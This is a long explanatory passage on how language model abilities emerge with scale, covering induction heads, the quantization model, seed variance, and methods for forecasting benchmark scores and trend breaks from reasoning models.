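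For their largest models they had only correlations, from 15 snapshots of each training run. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides somewhat stronger evidence, from removing induction heads. Without them, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial sequences, and a 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm. So induction heads matter in larger models, but the largest of the three evidently had other ways to do part of the task.

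This phase change, in which induction heads first appear, can't explain the jumps between models of different sizes, such as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's ability to add numbers that smaller versions could not. It happens at about the same point in training in models of many sizes, and afterwards the in-context learning score is about the same in all of them. Large models pass it in the first 1 or 2 percent of training.

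Training time and scale may be related, though. Du and colleagues found that models of three sizes began to improve on exam questions at the same pretraining loss. If a phase change comes at a certain loss, and small models never reach that loss, the same event would appear as a jump both during training and between models. Changing the task can also change when the jump happens. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified transformer the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

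### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

If networks learn skills suddenly, one might expect the loss to fall in steps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain why it needn't. They suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. Suppose the k-th quantum is needed for a share of tokens

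p(k) ∝ k^(−(α+1))

Then the loss of a model that has learned the first n quanta exceeds its floor by an amount proportional to n^(−α), which is a scaling law. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size, and the loss falls smoothly with size.

For example, suppose α = 1 and each token needs exactly one quantum. The loss on a token is 5 if the model lacks that quantum and 1 if it has it.

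| Quanta learned | Share of tokens that need the latest one | Share that need one not yet learned | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 39% | 2.57 |
| 10 | 0.61% | 5.8% | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.0061% | 0.60% | 1.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.000061% | 0.061% | 1.0024 |

When the model learns the 100th quantum, the probability it typically gives the right token jumps from 0.7 percent to 37 percent wherever that quantum matters. The average loss falls by only 0.00024, so the loss curve looks smooth even though a test of that one skill would show a sudden gain.

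Michaud and colleagues checked that this can happen by training networks on 500 parity puzzles at once, some much more common than others. The loss on each puzzle plateaued and then dropped, the networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency, and the overall loss followed a power law. But the researchers built the data to have this structure, so the experiment can't show that language has it too.

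The evidence from language is mixed. In Pythia, a family of openly available models, loss fell by about 17 percent for every tenfold increase in parameters, which corresponds to an α of 0.083. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, as the theory predicts for a token that needs a single quantum. On most tokens it fell at several sizes. The theory can explain this if those tokens need several quanta, but a theory in which all learning is gradual could explain it too. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete. They also had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops may be noise.

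They then tried to count quanta directly. They grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters of the smallest Pythia model a training step would change, and found groups for recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups should fall with rank according to an exponent of −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The difference is within the uncertainty, but an exponent of −1.24 implies that ten times more parameters would cut the loss by 42 percent, so this check could not rule out very different scaling laws. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory predicts the benefit of more parameters well but usually underestimates the benefit of more training steps. It proposes an alternative "Domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another.

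If the quantization model is even roughly right, we can't tell from a smooth loss curve which skills will come next. Pretraining teaches the skills that help predict the training text, starting with those needed most often. A skill that is rarely needed would come very late, and one that is never needed would not come at all, unless post-training supplied it or the AI could assemble it from other skills. A sceptic would therefore make a better case by showing that a skill is rarely needed to predict the training text than by showing that current AIs lack it.

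### Combining skills

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied such assembly in diffusion models, which generate images. They trained small models to draw circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training set contained only some of the eight combinations. The models learned those first, then combinations that differed from a training example in one property, around the 20th pass through the data, and then the one that differed in two, a small blue triangle, around the 40th. The ability to draw the small blue triangle appeared suddenly. The models had got shapes and sizes roughly right early on but kept using red, so they couldn't draw it until they learned to get the colour right.

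A simple formula describes the pattern. If a network has probability p of picking up a given skill at each step and never forgets it, the probability that it has all n skills after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 1 percent, the results are:

| Steps | One skill | Ten skills together |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 60% |
| 500 | 99% | 94% |

Multiplying the three properties is nearly the same calculation as for exact match, and the jump becomes smoother when the researchers average them instead. But as with arithmetic problems, a partly right answer is still wrong, so the product describes the task better than the average does.

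The formula suggests that complicated abilities follow quickly once simple ones are in place. A network has a 50 percent chance of having ten skills after 269 steps, and of having a hundred after only 495. This favors predictions of rapid progress, but it assumes that a network with all the skills can automatically combine them. Okawa and colleagues found a case where it couldn't. When the training examples linked the properties in a misleading way, the network drew small triangles instead of small circles. Further training with the missing combinations did not fix this, and in some cases overwrote what the network had already learned. The researchers warn against applying their results directly to large models. Experiments with photographs of faces reproduced the pattern only in part.

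### Training the same model hundreds of times

Nearly all plots of performance against scale use one training run per model size. Two runs with the same model size, data and settings can still turn out differently, because a random seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers with 250 different seeds at each size on a counting task, and with 200 seeds on addition. For counting, the models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to write sequences of 60. For addition, they trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. To succeed, a model had to learn a procedure that works on longer inputs than those it trained on.

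At many sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one that nearly always failed and one that did well. Some seeds therefore produced a scaling curve with a sudden jump, while others produced a nearly straight line. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, but the share of successful runs and their average score both rose mostly gradually.

This can mislead someone who trains only one model at each size. Suppose the chance of learning an ability is 10 percent for a small model, 30 percent for a medium one and 60 percent for a large one. The most likely result, with a probability of 38 percent, is that only the large model learns it, so the ability seems to appear suddenly at the largest size. There is also a 25 percent chance that all three models fail and the ability looks out of reach, even though one in ten small models would learn it.

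On the addition task, however, successful runs appeared abruptly once models had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret these thresholds as the minimum capacity the task requires. Most runs succeeded only in larger models, so researchers who train one model at each size may not see a success until they are past the minimum, and may overestimate how large a model has to be.

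One-layer models hit a real limit on counting. They were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on but never managed longer sequences, however wide the researchers made them. With two layers, about three quarters of runs succeeded. Someone who had tested only one-layer models could have correctly predicted that widening them further would fail, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from this that transformers can't count.

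Zhao and colleagues also found a possible explanation for U-shaped curves. As they widened the counting models, the average score fell and then recovered because the chance of success fell and then rose. The models that succeeded kept getting better as width increased. The researchers don't show that this explains the U shapes in large language models, where distractor tasks remain a plausible cause.

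The researchers checked whether the scoring rule had created the clusters by replacing exact match with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer. The runs still fell into two groups. This is stronger evidence against the metric explanation than a steep curve would be, because each model had learned either a procedure that extends to longer inputs or one that doesn't.

A grammar task shows the difference between the two groups more clearly. Models had to turn statements into questions, and the examples fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the main one. The statement "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" distinguishes the rules, because the first gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" With three layers, most of the 80 runs scored around 70 percent and followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100 percent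 and some scored zero, so the larger models were more consistent even when they followed the wrong rule.

Nobody can afford to train a large language model hundreds of times, so for their most realistic test Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which had already finished pretraining. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU exam questions. They repeated this with 80 different sets of random values, though their appendix mentions only 20 for one set of results. For the smaller model, the outcome depended on the share of exam questions in the mixture:

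| Exam questions in the mixture | Result on MMLU (guessing earns 25%) |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | Two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All runs around or above 25% |

The two clusters also appeared in the loss on the answers, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that they were a single group (p < 0.001). The general training loss varied smoothly from run to run, with no sign of clusters, so random variation in that loss can't explain the split.

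The successful runs had mainly learned the format of multiple-choice questions, since a score near zero, far below guessing, means that a model didn't produce a valid answer. The models had learned both the format and the subject matter before the researchers damaged them, so this was relearning. The random values affected only the last part of the network, and a full training run might vary more or less. At 10 percent exam questions, all runs of the larger model scored around or above guessing, which suggests that chance matters less with scale. But the larger model also made five passes through the data, compared with two for the smaller one, so size may not be the only reason.

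Applying this to frontier models therefore involves some guesswork. Chance should matter most for a single skill that models are just becoming able to learn, and much less for a broad test, where good and bad luck on individual skills average out. It should also matter less for abilities that a company deliberately trains, since more relevant data made the Qwen runs more consistent. But if a company trains only one model at a new size and that model lacks a particular skill, a second run at the same size might have it. This is a reason to be careful with predictions based on what one flagship model can't do.

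## Forecasting a capability before it appears

If scores on a task have stayed flat as models have grown, they don't show whether larger models will eventually succeed, and a failure at a new size may just be the result of an unlucky training run. This would matter much less if someone could forecast a model's scores before training it. To test a forecasting method, researchers usually fit a formula to the smaller models in a series and compare its predictions with the actual scores of the largest ones. The error is hard to judge without knowing the forecast's reach, which is how many times more compute the predicted model used than the largest model in the fit. An error of 2 percentage points would be impressive for a model that used a thousand times as much compute, but not for one that used only twice as much.

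### From compute to loss to accuracy

Loss is easier to forecast than task scores, so a common method goes through it in two steps. The first step uses training compute to predict the loss on the correct answers to a test. The second converts that loss into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss on the correct answers, b is the accuracy at chance, and a + b is the highest accuracy the curve can reach. Accuracy is halfway between b and a + b when L = L₀, and k sets how steeply it rises as the loss falls.

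*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this method to forecast the performance of its largest Llama 3 model. For the first step, Meta trained small models with up to 10²² FLOP, while the final model used 3.8 × 10²⁵, or 3,800 times as much. For the second step, it added older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small ones, though with different data and a different vocabulary. The forecast slightly underestimated the final score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Meta extrapolated a long way, but it showed the result for only one benchmark and gave no figure for the error. It could also use the Llama 2 models to see how loss relates to accuracy beyond the range of the small models. A developer trying to forecast an ability that no model has yet would not have such data.

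OpenAI skipped the middle step when it forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. It fitted a power law directly to compute:

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α·C^(−k)

The smaller models were trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and published a chart for the third easiest, where the prediction was very accurate. The other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

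OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of the groups. The method requires a pass rate for every model on every problem, and very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to measure. So the forecast covered problems that the smaller models could solve occasionally and excluded those where a sudden gain would have been most surprising. The average logarithm of the pass rates also differs from the usual score. If a model solves one problem 90 percent of the time and another 0.1 percent of the time, the ordinary average is 45 percent, but the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 3 percent.

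A later test suggests that forecasting across a thousandfold increase in compute is optimistic for this kind of fit. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) applied a similar power law to pass rates and repeatedly removed the larger models from the fit. The forecasts were useful as long as the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable.

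Averaging over many tasks makes forecasting easier. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre and colleagues fitted a law that relates loss to average task performance, and left predicting performance on individual tasks to future work. Predicting the average is useful for choosing how to train a model, but it doesn't show whether that model will be able to do a particular task.

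### Loss thresholds and other shortcuts

Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes began to improve on exam questions at the same pretraining loss. Someone who knows the loss threshold for an ability can extrapolate the loss to calculate how much compute a model needs to reach it.

A small error in estimating the loss at which a capability appears leads to a large error in estimating the compute needed, especially near the irreducible loss. Suppose the corrected Chinchilla formula holds exactly, and a forecaster's estimate of the threshold loss is off by 0.01. If the threshold is near Chinchilla's own loss, the compute estimate will be off by a factor of about 1.4. If it is near the loss a model would reach with a hundred times more compute than Chinchilla, the factor is more than 2.

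Researchers also can't find a threshold until some model has crossed it. The threshold can then help predict when other models trained on similar data will gain the same ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models with equal pretraining loss have the same capabilities even if they differ in size, architecture or vocabulary, but only when their pretraining data are the same. A threshold found in one company's models may therefore not apply to another's.

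Ruan and colleagues (2024) used the benchmark scores of existing public models instead of training a new series. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) summarises their method, which looks for a common scale of capability in those scores. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a few combined scores, called principal components, can stand in for a long list of results. A forecaster can then relate these components to compute and to performance on a new task. The method needs scores that differ across many models, so it can't start from a benchmark on which every model scores at chance.

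Finetuning, which means training an already trained model further on examples of a task, can make an ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. In 2024, Snell and colleagues finetuned small models on different amounts of task data, fitted a law to the results, and used it to estimate when larger models would show the ability without finetuning. In some cases this worked for models with up to about four times the compute. That is a short range, but the method predicted when scores would first rise above chance, which is harder than predicting how fast they will rise afterwards.

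### Why wrong options matter

Multiple-choice tests cause a problem that a better forecast of the loss can't solve. The grade depends on whether the model gives the right option more probability than each wrong one, while the loss on the correct answer depends only on the right option. The invented figures below show three models answering the same question:

| Model | Probability of the right option | Highest probability of a wrong option | Loss on the right option | Grade |
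|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3.91 | Right |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.30 | Wrong |
| Large | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 | Right |

The loss falls by 1.61 each time, but the grade goes from right to wrong and back to right. This could easily happen on a question about a country's capital. A model that has learned only that the answer should be a city will raise the probability of every city on the list, including the wrong ones.

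Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues therefore argue that forecasters need to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale, and suggest that scaling laws for those probabilities might be possible. Their explanation fits earlier results in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, where more than half of individual tasks were predictable with less than 10 percent error, but some, particularly multiple-choice ones, had much larger errors.

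Changes in the grades on single questions partly cancel out across a large test. This helps explain how Meta could forecast scores on ARC Challenge, even though the grade on any one question may be unpredictable. The changes cancel out less on a small test, or when one tempting wrong option causes errors on many questions at once, as in the inverse-scaling tasks.

### How often tasks scale smoothly

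In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) separately examined each of the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, it got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, was noisy, or rose suddenly.

Other researchers sometimes cite this result as evidence that most forecasts fail. Patel and colleagues, for example, describe it as showing that the majority of such fits don't extrapolate reliably. But the 39 percent is a count of curve shapes. A task passed if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as

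performance = a·e^(cL) + b

A breakthrough task failed this test even if a sigmoid could have fit it well. The count shows that nobody should assume a new task will follow a simple curve, but it doesn't measure how large a more flexible method's errors would be.

Some of the irregular tasks may also have looked irregular because of the models used. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research teams had both tested, and three followed different trends in the two sets of results. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one team's scores changed direction as the loss fell, while the other's improved steadily. The teams had used different numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one team found no trend because its models' losses were too similar, but the other team's results showed a trend across a wider range of losses. A forecaster with only the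 narrow range might have concluded that scale made no difference.

To compare models trained on different data, researchers measure their loss on a common text, and the choice of text can change the result. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, models trained on two collections of web text followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages. When they measured it on computer code, one collection looked much better than the other. On a test of conversational questions, the same switch reversed which collection looked better.

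### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They first rescale accuracy so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. On a four-option test, for example, 40 percent becomes 0.2. They then fit the rescaled accuracy Q to training compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

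This has the same form as the exact-match formula, and it gives an S-shaped curve without a separate step for the loss. If α were 0.2, ten times more compute would raise a model's score on the four-option test from 40 to 52 percent.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. Over 12 benchmarks, the predictions missed by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the average error was 1.5 points for the direct method and 4.4 to 4.7 points for two versions of the two-step method. The researchers say the two-step method does worse because an error in the predicted loss grows when the second formula converts the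 loss into accuracy.

Krajewski and colleagues left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores varied too much to help. This is sensible if the aim is a good fit, but it means the method can forecast how an ability will grow only after it has appeared. They acknowledge that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks.

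The forecast also applies only to one mixture of data. When the researchers trained a second series of models on web text, without the code and maths data used for the first, its scores on programming and maths tests were at chance. Anyone who had studied only the second series might have blamed the method or the scale, when the failure came from the training data.

### Two curves through the same points

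An invented example shows why near-chance scores are so uninformative. A developer has tested three models on a four-option exam, each with ten times more compute than the one before, and wants to know what the next tenfold increase will bring. Let x be the logarithm to base 10 of compute relative to the largest existing model, so that x = 0 for that model and 1 for the next. Two sigmoids fit the scores:

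Curve A = 25 + 70 / (1 + e^(−4(x − 1)))

Curve B = 25 + 5 / (1 + e^(−3(x − 0.35)))

| Compute, relative to the largest existing model | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.1 | 25.0% | 25.1% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| 10 | 60.0% | 29.4% |
| 100 | 93.7% | 30.0% |

Under curve A, the developer is one step away from a breakthrough, while under curve B the models will never score above 30 percent. The curves differ by less than 0.1 percentage points at every existing model, and the random error on a test of 1,000 questions is about 1.4 points. Telling them apart would take a test with about two million questions. A flat line at 25 percent would also fit reasonably well.

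The forecast would still be uncertain even if we knew that the models will eventually reach 95 percent. A gentler curve with that ceiling, 25 + 70 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 2))), also gives 26.3 percent for the largest model. At ten times the compute, it predicts 33 percent, while curve A predicts 60.

Forecasts based on near-zero scores can be badly wrong. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the near-zero maths competition scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models. It predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would get almost everything right. The true score was 12 percent, 88 points below the forecast.

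### Measuring with hints

van Adrichem and colleagues made the test easier until the small models scored above zero. One method shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. A third combines the model's predictions with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution. The researchers vary the amount of help, H, and fit one curve to all the results. Above a minimum score, and with adjustable limits, accuracy follows a sigmoid of

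β₁·log C + β₂·H + β₃

In this formula, help and compute can replace each other at a fixed rate. If half a solution raises scores as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, then a small model's score with half a solution indicates what a model with a hundred times its compute would score without help. To make the forecast, the researchers put the larger model's compute into the formula and set the help term, H, to zero.

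They tested this on GSM8K with models trained on 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Without hints, every model below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5 and 2 percent. The version with a stronger model used only results from models up to 10²⁰ FLOP, yet it predicted the score of the largest model, which had a thousand times more compute, to within 3 points of the actual 25.9 percent. A sigmoid fitted to the same models' ordinary scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and one fitted only to the three smallest models gave a prediction that was too high.

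Across several model families and three maths and reasoning benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. For most families, the forecast was the average of the two methods that show the model part of the solution. On the GSM8K series, one tended to predict too high and the other too low at long range, so the average was accurate partly because their errors cancelled out.

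With the stronger-model method, the average error on the GSM8K series also fell from 10.2 points to 3.3 when the researchers averaged several training runs at most model sizes instead of using only the original runs, mostly one per size. This fits the evidence that chance can decide whether a particular run learns a skill.

The main comparison doesn't show whether the method predicts abilities that then fail to appear, because it left out families in which every model scored zero on the ordinary test. The researchers considered those predictions trivial. The hints also require a worked solution, so the method can't forecast when models will solve problems that people haven't, such as proving an open conjecture.

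### Predicting the rest of a training run

A developer who has already started training can use the early part of the run to forecast the rest. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a small neural network that learned from 144 earlier training runs how scores on 66 tasks usually develop. It uses the first 20 percent of a new run to predict scores over the remaining 80 percent.

The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for sigmoid fits from loss to accuracy. The sigmoid fits had an advantage in this comparison, because they used the true loss at each later point instead of a predicted one. The network's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, since the ranges that should have contained 80 percent of the later scores contained 77.6 percent.

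These errors are less impressive when compared with the range of the scores. On the MMLU exam questions, always predicting the average score from the earlier runs would have given an error of 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the sigmoid and 2.0 for the network. Most of the network's advantage came from seeing the earlier scores. A version that received no information about loss achieved about 90 percent of the improvement over the sigmoid, which is a reason to doubt forecasts of a single task that rely on average loss.

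Patel and colleagues looked for a better substitute for loss. They gave the model an expert's solution and measured how well it predicted each token, for example by how often the expert's next token was among the model's top five guesses. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict an expert's solution well, so this measure can improve before the benchmark score does. The measure has 80 variants, and for each benchmark the researchers chose the one that extrapolated best in tests within the early part of the run.

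Patel and colleagues used a new measure, taken from the first 80,000 steps of one training run of a 7-billion-parameter model, to predict the model's scores after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The average error over ten multiple-choice benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from ordinary loss and 5.5 for predictions from compute. The errors varied a lot by task. On HellaSwag, the error was 0.3 points with the new measure and 9.4 with loss, but on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it was 6.9 points with the new measure and almost zero with compute. For hard reasoning tests, they showed that the measure itself follows a predictable curve in pretraining, but they did not extrapolate accuracy.

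### Why the findings disagree

The studies set themselves very different problems, so their errors can't be ranked directly:

| Study | Evidence used | Reach in compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, HumanEval | Smaller models' pass rates | At least 1,000 times | Accurate on most groups, hardest problems excluded |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Small models and older Llama 2 models | 3,800 times | Slight underestimate on one benchmark |
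| Krajewski and colleagues | Runs at least 5 points above chance | Up to 6.7 times | 1.5 or 2.0 points |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | First fifth of the same run | Up to 5 times | 2.0 points |
| Patel and colleagues | Early part of the same run | 18 times | 2.4 points |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, GSM8K | Small models with hints | 1,000 times | Under 3 points |

The studies disagree partly because only some kept the data fixed. Krajewski and colleagues trained each series on one mixture, with one architecture and training recipe, and found smooth curves. In 2025, Lourie and colleagues combined several collections of text and compared teams with different procedures, and found that trends changed or disappeared. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* tested the effect more directly by applying sigmoid fits to model families that differed in data, size and architecture from those used for fitting.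 The errors were about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models. A company that keeps the same recipe is in a better position to forecast its own next model than an outsider comparing models from several companies.

The choice of tasks matters as much. Krajewski and colleagues used 12 popular benchmarks on which their models had already made progress. The 46 tasks in the 2025 study included some from BIG-Bench, where most tasks had not improved smoothly. Accuracy may therefore be fairly predictable on established benchmarks but still scale irregularly on most of a broader set of tasks.

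Much of the apparent success also comes from forecasting only a short way beyond the data. Predicting the next part of a curve that is already rising is much easier than predicting when a flat curve will start to rise. Even the loss becomes hard to forecast at scales far beyond the data. In 2026, Lourie and colleagues fitted the same scaling law several times, each time using a different sample of 128 runs at each of four model sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data, but they gave greatly varying estimates of the floor, the loss that remains however large the model gets, and the floor dominates the forecast at large scale.

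Careful tuning improved predictions for models not much larger than those tested, because small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters. When the researchers tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, they found no scaling law. With 256 combinations, they found an accurate law that held for a model about eight times larger than any used to fit it. Poor tuning may therefore explain some earlier reports that small models scale unpredictably. But these results concern loss, and the researchers warn that small experiments have limited power to predict capabilities when the data change.

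A forecast can also fail within a familiar range of compute because training methods improve. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of open models to estimate the best scores developers typically reach after post-training with a given amount of pretraining compute. Their curve marks the score that 98 percent of models fall below at each amount of compute. They fitted it to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, using only amounts of compute found in both periods.

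On four of six benchmarks the curve held up well, with the share of newer models below it staying within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On difficult maths problems, newer models kept exceeding it. Models straight out of pretraining scored far below the curve in maths but close to it on a test of knowledge, so better post-training is probably one reason newer models exceeded the maths curve. Anyone who had treated the older maths curve as a limit on what a given amount of pretraining compute could achieve would have been wrong, even if no one had trained a larger model.

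## Breaks in the trend from new training methods: the loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

A change of method, such as better post-training, can make progress sudden in calendar time even when each method improves smoothly with scale. The largest known example began around the time many people concluded that progress was slowing.

### The reported wall

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that the leading companies were gaining less than they had hoped from larger pretraining runs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. People soon began saying that pretraining had "hit a wall". This could mean that the loss had stopped falling in the way scaling laws predict, that it was still falling but the models gained too little useful ability to justify the spending, or that the larger runs had gone wrong for practical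 reasons. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because the companies kept their loss curves secret.

In August 2025, pretraining was still giving smaller returns than in the past, according to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, which added that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that pretraining's scaling laws were exhausted and the newer methods were levelling off too, so progress would plateau by the end of 2025 unless someone found a new architecture.

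Those newer methods were mainly reinforcement learning for reasoning models. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki dates the first convincing results to mid-2023, in an OpenAI research project called RLSlow. The first reasoning model came out more than a year later, in September 2024. The change surprised the public, but a few people inside OpenAI had grounds for a forecast that nobody outside could have made.

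Gains within a single training method can be quite regular. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that the scores of its model MAI-Thinking-1 on maths and programming tests rose log-linearly over thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, meaning that each doubling of the number of steps added roughly the same number of points. The trend breaks when developers switch to a new method with a different curve, so even a careful extrapolation from earlier models' scores only projected the curve of the old method.

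### One scale for many tests

Most benchmarks can't show a break in several years of progress, because early models score near zero on the hard ones and later models get nearly everything right on the easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI reports ECI scores for 264 models, most of which have been tested on only some of the benchmarks.

The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

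score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's capability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A fitting program chooses all the values together so that the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this formula for single maths questions, and the ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

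Here is how two invented benchmarks would behave, both with a = 0.1:

| Capability θ | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 140 | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 170 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | 2% |
| 140 | 50% | 5% |
| 150 | 73% | 12% |
| 160 | 88% | 27% |

The first benchmark measures the weaker models well, and the second becomes informative as scores on the first approach the maximum. Models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared through other models that were tested on both.

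However, a step from 130 to 140 on the ECI is "the same size" as one from 150 to 160 only by a convention of the formula. *General capability and capabilities generally* compares the index to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 isn't the same increment as the gap between 115 and 130. It also warns that the ECI and METR's time horizons both speed up in 2024, but may do so because of a shared flaw in measurement, so one doesn't necessarily confirm the other.

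With that caution, the break of 2024 is fairly clear. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it in April of that year, after which the best score rose 90 percent faster than before. Growth in time horizons sped up by 40 percent in October. April is five months before the first reasoning model came out, but the estimated date is only approximate because few models set new records in any year.

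In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later models. For the ECI, time horizons and a maths index, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on any one measure, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

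The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It uses WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning hasn't targeted such conditions, but its analysis could also have missed an acceleration because it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on maths and programming, where a machine can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The acceleration may therefore not extend to AI capabilities in general.

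There is also reason to expect part of the break in the trend to be temporary. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a company can increase that compute a hundredfold while only roughly doubling its total training compute. Once the two are equal, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total compute budget.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Pretraining loss misses what reinforcement learning adds to the base model, the model as pretraining leaves it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, illustrated this in December 2026 with his own company's models and OpenAI's. These are the figures as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report:

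| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's ECI, though some accounts treat them as ordinary ECI values. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, couldn't get a clear explanation of how the two indexes differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more programming and agent tasks, while progress in maths drives Epoch AI's at the top end.

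From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. A forecaster who knew only the losses in the table would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3, but o3 scored 12 points higher. But GPT-4.5 is also evidence against the first version of the wall. It is not a reasoning model, and it was the only much larger base model OpenAI trained in this period. Its loss was lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher.

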